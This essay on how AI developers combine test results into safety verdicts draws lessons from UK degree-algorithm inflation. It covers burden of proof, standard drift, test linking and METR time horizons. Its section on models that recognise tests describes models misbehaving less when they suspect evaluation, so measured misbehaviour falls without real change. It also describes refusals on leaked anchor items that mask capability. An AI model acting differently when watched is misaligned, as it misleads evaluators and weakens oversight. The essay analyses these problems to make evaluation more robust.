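A borderline rule gives some students a higher degree class if they fall just short of it. The Office for Students' *Regulating student awards* describes a version that awards a first for an average of 68% if the student also scored 70% in enough modules. Times Higher Education's *Upgrading all borderline students’ degree classes ‘unacceptable’* (2017) reported that universities' representative bodies had warned that algorithms must not in effect lower the threshold.

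Many universities also drop a student's worst marks, a step called discounting. Wonkhe gives the example of a student with four modules at 75 and two at 55. The plain average is 68.3, an upper second, but without the two 55s it is 75.

Taking the better of two methods never lowers a student's class, and it raises some students' classes whenever the methods disagree. The Office for Students objects that the most favourable result may not be the most accurate, but it does not object to borderline rules of the kind described above, which also give students the better of two results.

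### How far the rules differ

*Degree algorithms, grade inflation and equity* (Allen, 2018) applied a range of algorithms to the same marks from one degree programme. The share of firsts over three years ranged from 16% to 32%, depending on the algorithm.

In January 2020 Allen compared 127 universities' published rules for calculating degree results. Of these, 107 based the degree on years two and three, 13 used only the final year and seven used all three years, but none took a plain average of all marks. One hypothetical student would have received 64.5 at Abertay, an upper second, and 76.65 at Coventry, a first. Another with the same overall average but steadier marks would have received an upper second everywhere. The more generous rules therefore favour students with uneven marks.

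Universities UK's *Degree algorithm practice in 2020* found that about 30% of the 69 institutions surveyed ran each student's marks through several algorithms. About a third dropped some marks, and 85% had a borderline policy. Although 91% published their algorithms online, only eight institutions explained why they had chosen them.

Some of this variety is defensible. A university that counts every mark rewards consistency, while one that drops the worst marks lets students recover from a bad month. But an employer who sees only "upper second" cannot tell which approach the university took.

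### The regulator's three investigations

In September 2022, the Office for Students opened investigations into the University of West London, St Mary's University in Twickenham and Teesside University because it was concerned about the national rise in top degrees. For each university, it applied the old and new rules to the same marks from one group of students, so better teaching could not explain any difference. The table compares the rules before and after each university's main change.

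| University | Students | Firsts under old rules | Firsts under new rules | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West London | 856 | 36.1% | 40.7% | Past breach |
| St Mary's | 557 | 28.0% | 35.8% | Past breach |
| Teesside | 1,550 | 37.5% | 39.0% | No breach |

The Office for Students' *University of West London compliance relating to assessment and awards* reports that in 2015 the university began calculating each student's result in two ways, one weighting the years equally and one counting only the final year, and using the better result. It also began dropping the worst sixth of each year's credits. The university had compared itself with seven others and decided that its own rules put its students at a disadvantage. It later abandoned the final-year calculation but still drops the worst credits. Under its 2022 rules, before any borderline adjustments, this step alone raises the share of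 firsts and upper seconds from 72.7% to 80.1%.

St Mary's changed its rules partway through a year, with immediate effect. The Office for Students' *St Mary’s University, Twickenham compliance relating to assessment and awards* records that the university had also aimed to raise its share of firsts and upper seconds to 62% in the first year and 73% by 2025. The share rose from 61.4% to 72.8% in the first year. In 2019 the university concluded that students' attainment had not caused the increase, but it kept the rules for new students until 2021 and for some existing students until 2025.

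Both universities breached a condition that took effect in May 2022, because they were still using the older rules for some students. The regulator took no further action over the breaches because both had designed stricter rules before the condition took effect. At Teesside, it judged the increase too small to be statistically significant. It found that all three universities were at increased risk of a future breach, and they agreed to review their rules.

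Kernohan (2026), an editor at Wonkhe, objects that the regulator found no current grade inflation at any of the three universities, and that its statistical model of expected grades is too simple. He is right about the findings. But putting the same marks through two sets of rules shows that the rules changed students' results, and this comparison does not depend on the model.

The Office for Students' *Bachelors’ degree classification algorithms* (2025) called it "inherently inflationary" to drop the lowest marks or to take the best of several results. The regulator did not ban either step, but asked universities that planned to keep them to report this by 31 July 2026. Wonkhe's *Superseding a bad mark isn’t the same as deleting it* (2026) reported, from conversations rather than data, that some universities had dropped both steps and then widened their borderline zones or given more weight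 to the final year. If so, they kept much the same spread of degree classes by changing parts of the algorithm that the regulator had left alone.

### Why examiners cannot see the problem

An external examiner could read all of the first student's work, agree with every mark, and still not know whether the university would award a first or an upper second, because the difference arises after the examiner has finished.

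Teesside University cited its external examiners as evidence that its degree classes were sound. The regulator, the Office for Students, found this insufficient because examiners often sample individual modules and do not routinely compare a student's whole record with the final class (*Teesside University compliance relating to assessment and awards*).

To detect the problem, an examiner would need complete sets of marks, the algorithm, and other universities' algorithms to compare it with. The regulator suggests having outside academics read the work of typical students and of students just above and below each boundary, and judge whether each deserved the class awarded. It wants universities to include people other than their current examiners.

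Evaluators who check only an AI developer's test scores miss the same problem. If developers published each result with the rule they used to turn it into a verdict, outsiders could apply one company's rule to another company's results, as Allen did with students' marks.

### Four tests of one hazard

Suppose a developer runs four tests of the same hazard, and its model scores 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.7 times the threshold. If crossing on any one test is enough, the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer requires a majority of tests or takes the average, which is 0.9, it has not. The developer could also drop the 1.2 as an outlier, which would lower the average to 0.8. Developers have an incentive to discount high scores here, rather than low ones, because they want to score low on dangerous capabilities.

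The right rule for combining test results depends on how the tests relate to the hazard. If each test measures a separate route to serious harm, crossing the threshold on one should be enough to judge the model dangerous. A model that can break into well-protected networks is dangerous even if it writes unconvincing scam emails. If the tests measure steps that an attacker must complete in sequence, and nobody else can supply the missing ones, a low score on one step may be reassuring. Averaging makes sense only when the tests are repeated measurements of the same ability.

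The number of tests also affects the verdict. A developer that averages scores could lower the average from 0.9 to 0.8 by adding two easy-to-pass tests on which the model scores 0.6. Under an "any test" rule, adding tests instead makes a false alarm more likely. A harmless model with a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold on each of 20 independent tests would cross it on at least one about 64% of the time.

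Some universities defend dropping low marks because they want a degree to reflect a student's best work. The same argument would make AI developers stricter. A test of dangerous capability is also meant to find the best a model can do, so developers would keep the 1.2 and give less weight to the 0.7.

### How recent results became verdicts

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI combined test results with expert assessments and concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. By 3 September, it had stated that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. Applying these conditions still requires judgement, because OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many"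 and which ones are well protected.

Anthropic gave expert judgement more weight in its verdict on novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's outside review of the verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it depended mostly on exercises run by people. Anthropic in effect treated strategic judgement and original ideas as necessary steps, so the model's weakness in them kept it below the threshold regardless of its other scores. Because the threshold is a description rather than a score, expert judgement can outweigh a worrying test result without anyone having to record an override. The public accounts of this verdict do not identify any test result that experts overrode.

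Anthropic also used three different comparisons within two months to decide whether its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. In June, it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold because the model was well below the company's human engineers and was improving at the expected rate. It then ruled out the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 because that model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Claude Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic relied on its judgement that the model was not close to replacing research staff and had not dramatically sped up research.

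Each comparison is reasonable, and comparing a weaker model with a stronger one saves a lot of work. But the verdict on Sonnet 5 is no more reliable than the earlier one on Mythos 5. Readers also need to know who makes the final decision. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company collects internal feedback on the test results before its Responsible Scaling Officer decides.

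### Who has to prove what

The Teesside case shows how the burden of proof can change a verdict. The regulator wanted statistically significant evidence that the new rules had raised results before it would find a breach, and it had no such evidence. But it also wanted the university to show that its degree classes matched students' achievement before it would clear the university of future risk, and the university could not. The regulator therefore found "no breach" and "increased risk" from the same evidence.

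Developers and evaluators face the same choice. Suppose each of the four scores above could be off by 0.25 in either direction, so the true value behind the 1.2 could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.45. If the errors are independent, the average is more precise, at 0.9 give or take 0.125.

| Verdict rule | Scores taken at face value | Developer must show the model is below the threshold | Evaluator must show the model has crossed |
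|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Majority of tests | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Average | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |

If the developer has the burden of proof, three of the four tests fail to rule out a crossing, and so does the average, which could be as high as 1.025. If the evaluator has it, even the result of 1.2 is too uncertain to establish a crossing. In this example, who has the burden of proof matters more than which of the three rules is used.

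The burden of proof also affects how carefully developers test. If a model crosses the threshold by solving half the tasks in a test, and the developer runs only 25 tasks, an evaluator would need to see about 18 successes to be confident that it had crossed, so the model could solve 17 and still pass. If the developer had to show that the model was below the threshold, it could pass with no more than about seven successes. With 100 tasks, it could pass with about 40. Developers therefore have a reason to run larger tests when the burden is on them and smaller tests when it is on evaluators.

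For dangerous capabilities, the developer should bear the burden of proof. It controls the model and most of the evidence, and outsiders would suffer much of the harm if a dangerous model wrongly passed. OpenAI took this approach in its August conclusion by acting on what it could not rule out. Anthropic did not clearly do so with Mythos 5, which it judged below the threshold for novel weapons even though it called the judgement much less clear than before. It might well have reached the opposite verdict if it had asked only whether it could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

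To meet this burden, a developer would only have to show, after a serious effort at elicitation, that the model is below a stated level with a stated confidence. It would not have to prove that the model will never do something, which nobody can prove. If it failed, it would usually have to strengthen its protections or do more testing, and it could still release the model.

### A rule fixed before testing

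A developer should give its verdict rule to an outside evaluator before testing begins and publish the rule with the results. If it chooses the rule after seeing the four scores, it can pick one that produces the verdict it wants. The rule should cover the following.

1. **Tests.** It lists the tests that count, the threshold for each, and whether they measure separate routes to harm, necessary steps or the same ability.
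2. **Combination.** One crossing is enough for separate routes. Repeated measurements of the same ability count as an average, with weights that the developer sets in advance.
3. **Burden of proof.** The model counts as having crossed unless the top of the range of uncertainty is below the threshold.
4. **Missing results.** A faulty or abandoned test doesn't count as evidence of safety until evaluators have repaired and rerun it.
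5. **Exceptions.** Anyone who departs from the rule records the verdict it would have produced, the reason for the exception, the evidence and the person who approved it.

If the four tests measured separate routes, the model would have crossed under this rule. If they all measured the same ability, it would still count as having crossed, because the average might be as high as 1.025. The developer could then run four times as many tasks, which would roughly halve the uncertainty. If the average stayed at 0.9, its range would narrow to about 0.84 to 0.96, and the model would pass.

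The main objection is that nobody can write a rule for every surprise. A test's answers may have leaked into the training data, or a model may show a dangerous ability that no test covers. Experts need some freedom to respond, but the universities' experience suggests limiting it. Universities UK found that 12 institutions had moved away from academic discretion because they thought it led to inconsistent results. Teesside's old rules told examination boards that discretion "should always be exercised to the benefit of the student", so it could only raise results. A developer's managers would often be tempted to use their discretion in the company's favour.

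Exceptions should therefore be easier to make in the cautious direction. Experts who see an unexpected danger should be able to declare a threshold crossed even if every test suggests otherwise. The developer should need an outside evaluator's agreement to declare a model safe when it has crossed a threshold under the rule.

Wonkhe's article distinguishes three ways to stop a low mark from deciding a degree. A university can ignore the mark, set it aside for documented circumstances such as illness, or replace it with the result of a prompt reassessment. A developer that doubts its score of 1.2 has the same options. Ignoring the score is indefensible. Setting it aside requires evidence of a fault in the test and leaves a gap in the results, whereas rerunning the repaired test produces new evidence. The developer should publish both scores so that readers can judge whether the repair was fair.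 OpenAI (2026) did something similar when it updated some of Astra's alignment tests after release, adding a dated note to the system card and putting the results from the new versions in an appendix.

Exceptions also need an end date. West London had approved stricter degree rules for 2019–20, but when the pandemic arrived it adopted emergency rules very similar to the generous ones it was replacing. The stricter rules did not fully apply until 2022–23. Some allowance for the disruption was reasonable, and the university limited its last extension to one group of students. An exception to an AI verdict rule should lapse after three months or when the developer next changes the model, whichever comes first, unless the outside evaluator agrees to renew it.

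## Keeping the standard the same from year to year

### The rise in first-class degrees

Even if a developer keeps its verdict rule fixed, a pass can come to mean less if the tests get easier or the judges more generous. Degree grades in England are a well-documented example. The Office for Students' *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026) covers full-time UK students at 142 institutions and reports that 15.8% of graduates got first-class degrees in 2010–11. The share rose every year until 2020–21, when it reached 37.7%, and had fallen to 28.8% by 2023–24, the latest year in the analysis.

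The regulator also estimated how many firsts universities would have given if they had kept awarding them as they did in 2010–11. Its statistical model adjusts for each graduate's university, subject, age and entry qualifications. The figures below are rounded.

| Year | Firsts awarded | Firsts expected | Unexplained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 15.8% | 15.9% | −0.1 |
| 2014–15 | 23.2% | 17.0% | 6.2 |
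| 2018–19 | 29.4% | 16.0% | 13.4 |
| 2020–21 | 37.7% | 15.8% | 21.9 |
| 2021–22 | 33.3% | 15.5% | 17.7 |
| 2023–24 | 28.8% | 17.7% | 11.1 |

An "unexplained" rise in first-class degrees may still be deserved. In its *Sector-level analysis of degree classifications over time* (2025), the Office for Students accepts that similar students may be achieving more than they used to, perhaps because of better teaching. It also lists causes that would amount to inflation, such as more generous degree algorithms and changes in assessment that do not reflect what students have learned. The BBC's *First-class degrees more than double in a decade* reports that when the share of firsts peaked, the regulator's head called the trend "unexplained grade inflation", while the National Union of Students objected that the phrase punished people who had worked hard.

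Better teaching is the least likely explanation for the changes in the pandemic years. The share of first-class degrees rose by 6.4 percentage points in 2019–20 and fell by 8.9 points in the three years after 2020–21. Students' real achievement is unlikely to have risen and fallen that fast, and universities had adopted "no detriment" policies to protect students' results from the disruption. The slower rise before 2019 is harder to interpret. Among students who had entered with three Ds at A-level, the main school-leaving examination, the share of firsts rose from 6.7% in 2010–11 to 23.9% in 2023–24. Either lower standards or teaching that helped weaker students most could have produced this increase.

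Coursework may have made it easier to get high marks. In *Subject to change*, a November 2026 report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Pflanz compared subjects across the UK from 2015 to 2025. The share of firsts and upper seconds rose by more than 10 percentage points in computing and the creative arts, but by less than 3 in highly quantitative sciences, which still rely mostly on in-person exams. However, the subjects with the largest rises also tended to start with the fewest top degrees, so some of them may have been marked more strictly than other subjects and then caught up. Separating these causes would require today's markers to grade a sample of students' work from 2010–11 without knowing its age.

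The regulator's benchmark has also changed. The graduates of 2022–23 and 2023–24 were the first whose A-level grades came from their teachers, after the government cancelled examinations. Those grades were unusually high, so the model predicted more firsts for these students. The expected share rose by 2.2 points in two years, which accounts for about a third of the fall in the unexplained share since 2021–22. Grade inflation in schools may therefore be hiding some of the grade inflation in universities, making the return to normal look larger than it is.

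### Why yearly reports missed a slow change

External examiners reported every year while the share of firsts rose, but a yearly report is a poor way to notice such a gradual rise. In most years before the pandemic, the share grew by between 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points, or about two extra firsts on a course with 100 students. If each student had a 20% chance of a first, luck alone would typically change the number by five or six from one year to the next. After ten years there would be about 20 extra firsts, far too many to blame on luck, but an examiner who serves for four years makes only three year-on-year comparisons.

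The question on the form also made drift hard to see. Examiners had to say whether standards were comparable with those at other universities. If every university became more generous at the same rate, examiners could truthfully answer yes every year.

A developer's standard can drift in the same way if it compares each model only with the one before. Suppose a company accepts a new model if its rate of misbehavior is at most one percentage point higher than its predecessor's, which seems a reasonable allowance for measurement error. With five releases in a year, the rate could rise from 2% to 7% without any model failing. The remedy is to compare every model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. The Office for Students uses 2010–11 as its fixed baseline.

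OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed baseline: it measures the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were whatever tools people already had, each new model would be measured against its recent predecessors, and a company could approach a serious hazard in small steps without crossing the threshold.

### Putting two tests on one scale

Evaluators cannot keep one test forever, since models eventually answer nearly everything correctly. They need to replace questions without moving the threshold, which they can do by linking the old test to the new one. A simple method uses a formula named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It places each model's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale, and gives the chance of a correct answer as

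1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance on easier questions. Suppose a model with an ability of 0.5 takes both this year's test, where every question has a difficulty of 0, and next year's, where every question has a difficulty of 1. A score above the limit means the model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

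| | This year's test (difficulty 0) | Next year's test (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's expected score | 62% | 38% |
| Verdict with an unchanged 50% limit | Crossed | Below |
| Equivalent limit | 50% | 27% |
| Verdict with the equivalent limit | Crossed | Crossed |

The 50% limit on this year's test corresponds to an ability of 0. A model with that ability would score 27% on the harder test, so 27% is the equivalent limit. If the company keeps the limit at 50%, it will pass a model next year that it would have stopped this year.

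Evaluators include some of the old questions, called anchor items, in the new test to measure how much harder it is. The natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model in the example gets 62% of the anchors right, for a value of 0.5, and 38% of the new questions, for a value of −0.5. The gap of 1 is how much harder the new questions are. This gap should be the same for models of any ability, so evaluators can average it over several models to get a more precise figure.

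The formula also explains why a nearly saturated test is uninformative. Going from 97% to 99% represents a slightly larger gain in ability than going from 27% to 50%, but on a 100-question test it is a difference of only two questions, and a couple of errors in the answer key could hide it.

Rasch's formula assumes that the same questions are hard for every model. This assumption often fails for AI models, for instance when a new model is much better at mathematics but no better at planning. If the gap between scores on the anchor questions and scores on the new questions varies widely from model to model, the tests are measuring different abilities, and evaluators should not link them with a single number.

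### When anchor items leak

Anchors have to stay secret because the link depends on them. The table shows what happens if the same model, whose ability is 0.5, was trained on some of them. Its score on the new questions is 38% in every case.

| What the model learned | Score on anchors | Apparent difficulty of the new test | Limit evaluators would set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 1.0 | 27% |
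| The answers to a quarter of the anchors | 72% | 1.4 | 19% |
| To refuse about two-fifths of the anchors | 38% | 0 | 50% |

If the model has memorised answers to the old test, the new test looks harder than it is and the limit is set too low. On a test of dangerous capability, this would cause false alarms. On a test of safeguards, where a higher score is better, a model with weak safeguards could pass by scoring 19%.

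Refusals do more damage on a capability test. A developer might, with good intentions, train its model to refuse leaked questions about viruses, but the new test would then look no harder than the old one. Evaluators would therefore keep the 50% limit and pass a model that should have failed.

Evaluators can detect either problem by testing an older model whose training ended before the leak. If the new questions are harder than the anchors by 1.0 for that model but by 1.4 for recent models, evaluators have good reason to suspect that the anchors leaked.

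### METR's time horizons

METR fixes its scale with human working times instead of anchor items. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then has AI models try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. METR's formula has the same form as Rasch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. It also includes an extra number for each model, which sets how steeply that model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

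The steepness matters when setting a threshold in hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of only about 1.2 hours. A limit of "eight-hour tasks" would stop the model under a 50% success rule but pass it under an 80% rule.

Human working time is an attractive yardstick because it should change slowly and people understand it, but the set of tasks has to grow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat. METR then re-estimated older models' horizons. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon went from about 16 times as long as GPT-4's to about 59 times as long, although neither model had changed.

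Most of the new figures were within the old margins of error, and METR published both sets with the data. It could produce new figures for only 14 of the 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. The estimated pace of progress since 2023 also changed, from a doubling every 165 days to one every 131 days.

By March the best models were close to the top of the revised scale. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the estimate depended on choices in the analysis. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to just over seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop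 reflected the small number of long tasks rather than a leak.

In another check, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change made the model more capable. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length. A ten-hour safety threshold would therefore have stopped the real model but not the more capable version.

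Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

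The trend in time horizons is steadier than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. These results are much more reassuring for someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving than for someone enforcing a limit, who needs an accurate figure for one model.

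### Why measurement is getting harder

In November, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One reason is that timing people on long tasks takes so much money and work. An online essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's rate of doubling, the best horizon would grow from 27 hours to 108 in a little over seven months. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 10,800 hours, and models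 might catch up before the work was finished. METR had already used estimates instead of timing people for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set.

The abilities in which people still lead are also harder to mark. METR's November update includes open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A program can use the same test every year to check whether software works. People who judge whether a research idea is useful may become stricter or more generous as models improve, so a change in scores could come from either the models or the judges.

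### Joining many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to avoid relying on one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, choosing the values that best fit all the published scores. The benchmarks need no questions in common because models tested on several benchmarks link them.

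Suppose model A scores 40% on an old benchmark and model B scores 60%. On a newer benchmark, B scores 30% and model C scores 50%. If both benchmarks separate models equally sharply, B is 0.81 log-odds units above A and C is 0.85 above B. C is therefore 1.66 above A, although the two were never run on the same benchmark. C would probably score about 78% on the old one.

This comparison depends entirely on B. If B had seen some of the old benchmark's answers and scored 75% instead of 60%, C's expected score would rise to about 88%, and so would every later estimate that relied on B. In a real index, many models link the benchmarks, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. But developers rarely test their newest models on old benchmarks or their old models on new ones, so the links across several years may be much weaker than one would expect from the number of benchmarks.

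A joined index also depends on which benchmarks exist. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up. The same index is the main public evidence for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is one reason METR limited that estimate to well-specified tasks.

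Converting from one scale to another adds further error. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons that others had calculated from Epoch AI's index with two companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. The comparison is fair evidence that a horizon from tidy test tasks does not apply to messy company work. It does not show that the charts are wrong about tidy tasks, because the companies chose their own tasks and definitions. A regulator could not safely apply a limit from one of these scales to another.

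### How developers' rules changed

The tests can stay the same while developers change what follows from them. The table gives four examples.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule | Effect on a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases | A model could be released only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below (2023) | A "High" model can be released with sufficient safeguards (2025) | "High" now describes the model's capability before safeguards |
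| OpenAI, persuasion | One of four areas with risk levels (2023) | Left to other company policies (2025) | The framework no longer gives a verdict |
| Anthropic, automated research | A model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher (2025) | AI doubles the rate of progress, or could replace all research staff at up to about five times the cost (2026) | A model could cross the old threshold and stay below the new one |
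| Anthropic, pausing | The company would pause if it lacked the required protections (2023) | It no longer promises this regardless of what rivals do (2026) | The consequences of crossing are less certain |

OpenAI's change of wording is easy to miss. The company could have released a model with strong safeguards under either version, but a reader who learns that it released a "High" model in 2026 might think it broke its 2023 rule.

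Some developers have also reserved the right to relax their rules in response to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote, and Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that it might follow its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones.

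There is a serious argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a careful company protects few people by withholding its own, and it may lose the customers and influence that let it promote better safeguards. But a model that failed could then pass a few days later only because another company had released a model in the meantime. The clauses can also let companies lower their requirements in response to one another. If one company blocks 80% of dangerous requests, a second could lower its requirement from 95% to 85% and still be more protective. A third company could then cite the second, and each would have followed its own rules.

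Developers can limit the harm by deciding whether a model crossed a threshold separately from how to respond. A competitor's release does not change what a model can do, so a developer should still announce that its model crossed the threshold and explain which protections it has relaxed and why. Outsiders could then count how often developers relaxed protections because of competition rather than evidence.

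### Telling an update from drift

Some changes to a standard are necessary. A change is an update if new evidence about the hazard or a fault in the test justifies it. It is drift if the requirement changes for some other reason or without anyone noticing.

Developers often have mixed reasons for changing a standard. Anthropic had found its earlier threshold for automated research hard to assess objectively, which is a good reason to replace it. But some models could cross the old threshold and still stay below the new one, which suited the company. Outsiders can't know a developer's motives, but they can ask it to justify the change with evidence, announce it before the results are known, and judge the same model under both versions.

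The most useful check is to judge the model under both the old and new rules. The Office for Students did the same when it applied a university's old and new degree rules to one group's marks. If the verdicts match, the change matters little. If the model passes only under the new rule, the company has to argue that the old one was wrong. METR's January revision does well by this standard because readers can see which faults METR fixed and how the changes affected each model it retested.

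The direction of changes over several years is informative too. If revisions were equally likely to make a standard stricter or looser, five in a row would all loosen it only about 3% of the time. A company that loosened its standard five times in a row should explain the pattern to the public, even if it has a good reason for each change.

### Models that recognise a test

Recognition affects tests of tendency most, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests and 1% of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the test cases, evaluators will measure misbehaviour in 8.2% of them. If the next model has the same two rates of misbehaviour but recognises 80% of the test cases, they will measure 2.8%. The company could then report that misbehaviour had fallen by about two-thirds, even though the new model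 would misbehave just as often with customers.

Models are especially likely to recognise old tests, because people publish and discuss them and later models train on those discussions. Keeping a test the same for comparison therefore makes it easier to recognise. Evaluators can estimate recognition by reading a model's written reasoning or asking it afterwards whether it thought the case was real, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They should publish the estimate beside each year's result and be suspicious of an improvement if recognition also rose. Where models may recognise a test, using fresh cases modelled on real use is worth some loss of comparability.

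### A yearly routine

Running four checks once a year on each important test would catch most of these problems. Developers release models more often than that, but they can use the latest link and limit until the next round of checks.

1. **Retest an archived model.** The developer keeps one exact version available to evaluators, who run it several times on last year's tasks, once with last year's software and settings and once with this year's. If its score changes with the old settings, something has gone wrong with the hosting or the marking. If it changes only with the new ones, the difference measures how much elicitation has improved. It may also show that the model was more capable than anyone realised when it first passed.

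2. **Keep secret anchors.** An outside body holds the anchor items and reuses most of them each year, retiring any that seem to have leaked. It runs them on computers where the developer cannot record the questions, or under an agreement that the developer will not. It also holds back a small reserve that it uses only every third year. Errors in yearly links can build up: a lean of 0.1 units a year is worth only about 2.5 points on a score near 50%, but after ten years it would add up to the full unit that separates a 50% limit from a 27% one. The reserve gives a direct link across the gap.

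3. **Rejudge old cases blind.** Evaluators receive old and new case files mixed together, without dates, names or verdicts. Suppose 30 borderline files from earlier years include 15 fails. If evaluators now pass ten of those 15 and fail only one of the 15 earlier passes, they have almost certainly become more lenient, since chance would produce so lopsided a split only about 1% of the time. A calibration round can show whether evaluators agree with each other this year, but not whether they have all moved together. Universities could do the same with old scripts, and Pflanz's proposal to give a common test to a sample of final-year students would supply the anchors they lack.

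4. **Publish what changed.** The developer lists every change to the tests, settings, threshold and required response, and gives the verdict before and after each one.

An invented example of such a list follows. The limit is 50%, and last year the archived model passed with 41%.

| Change | Archived model's score | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None (last year's test and rules) | 41% | Below |
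| Removed six tasks with faulty marking | 44% | Below |
| Doubled the token limit | 52% | Crossed |
| Raised the limit from 50% to 60% | 52% | Below |

The headlines report a pass in both years, but the list shows that the new model passes only because the company raised its limit. It also shows that the archived model would have crossed last year's limit if evaluators had both removed the faulty tasks and allowed twice as many tokens. The company may have had a good reason to raise the limit, but it would now have to explain that reason.

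## Comparing designs for auditing across developers

A developer can put its own tests, records and verdict rule in order, but it cannot ensure on its own that its pass means the same as a competitor's. Someone has to write a common standard, keep evaluators consistent with each other, examine every developer, notice drift, and refuse to pass models that don't meet the standard. Five kinds of arrangement now exist or have influential supporters, and most of them leave some of these tasks unassigned.

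### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The public could already use all six, and each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers. Both companies published their results in August.

Having developers test each other's models is the closest arrangement to external examining, in which people who do the same job at another institution review the work. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic showed how hard it is to say which model did better. On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined much less often and made more mistakes. A reviewer who counts mistakes would prefer Claude, but one who counts useful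 answers might prefer o3. The companies warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

When two companies review only each other, nobody can tell whether a high danger score reflects a dangerous model or a strict reviewer. Suppose company A gives B's model a danger score of 40 and B gives A's model 50, so A's model looks worse. If both also test C's model, and A gives it 50 while B gives it 60, then B scores 10 points higher than A, and A's and B's models are equally dangerous. Six developers could get this overlap by forming a circle in which each tests the models of the next two. A round would take 12 reviews and give every model two reviewers. No two companies would review each other, so the design would comply with the British ban on reciprocal examining.

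The calculation assumes that B is equally strict with everyone, which is doubtful when the companies are rivals. In September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would add national rivalry to commercial rivalry. Reviewers also need their competitor's permission to test its models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, though it said that safety testing could continue.

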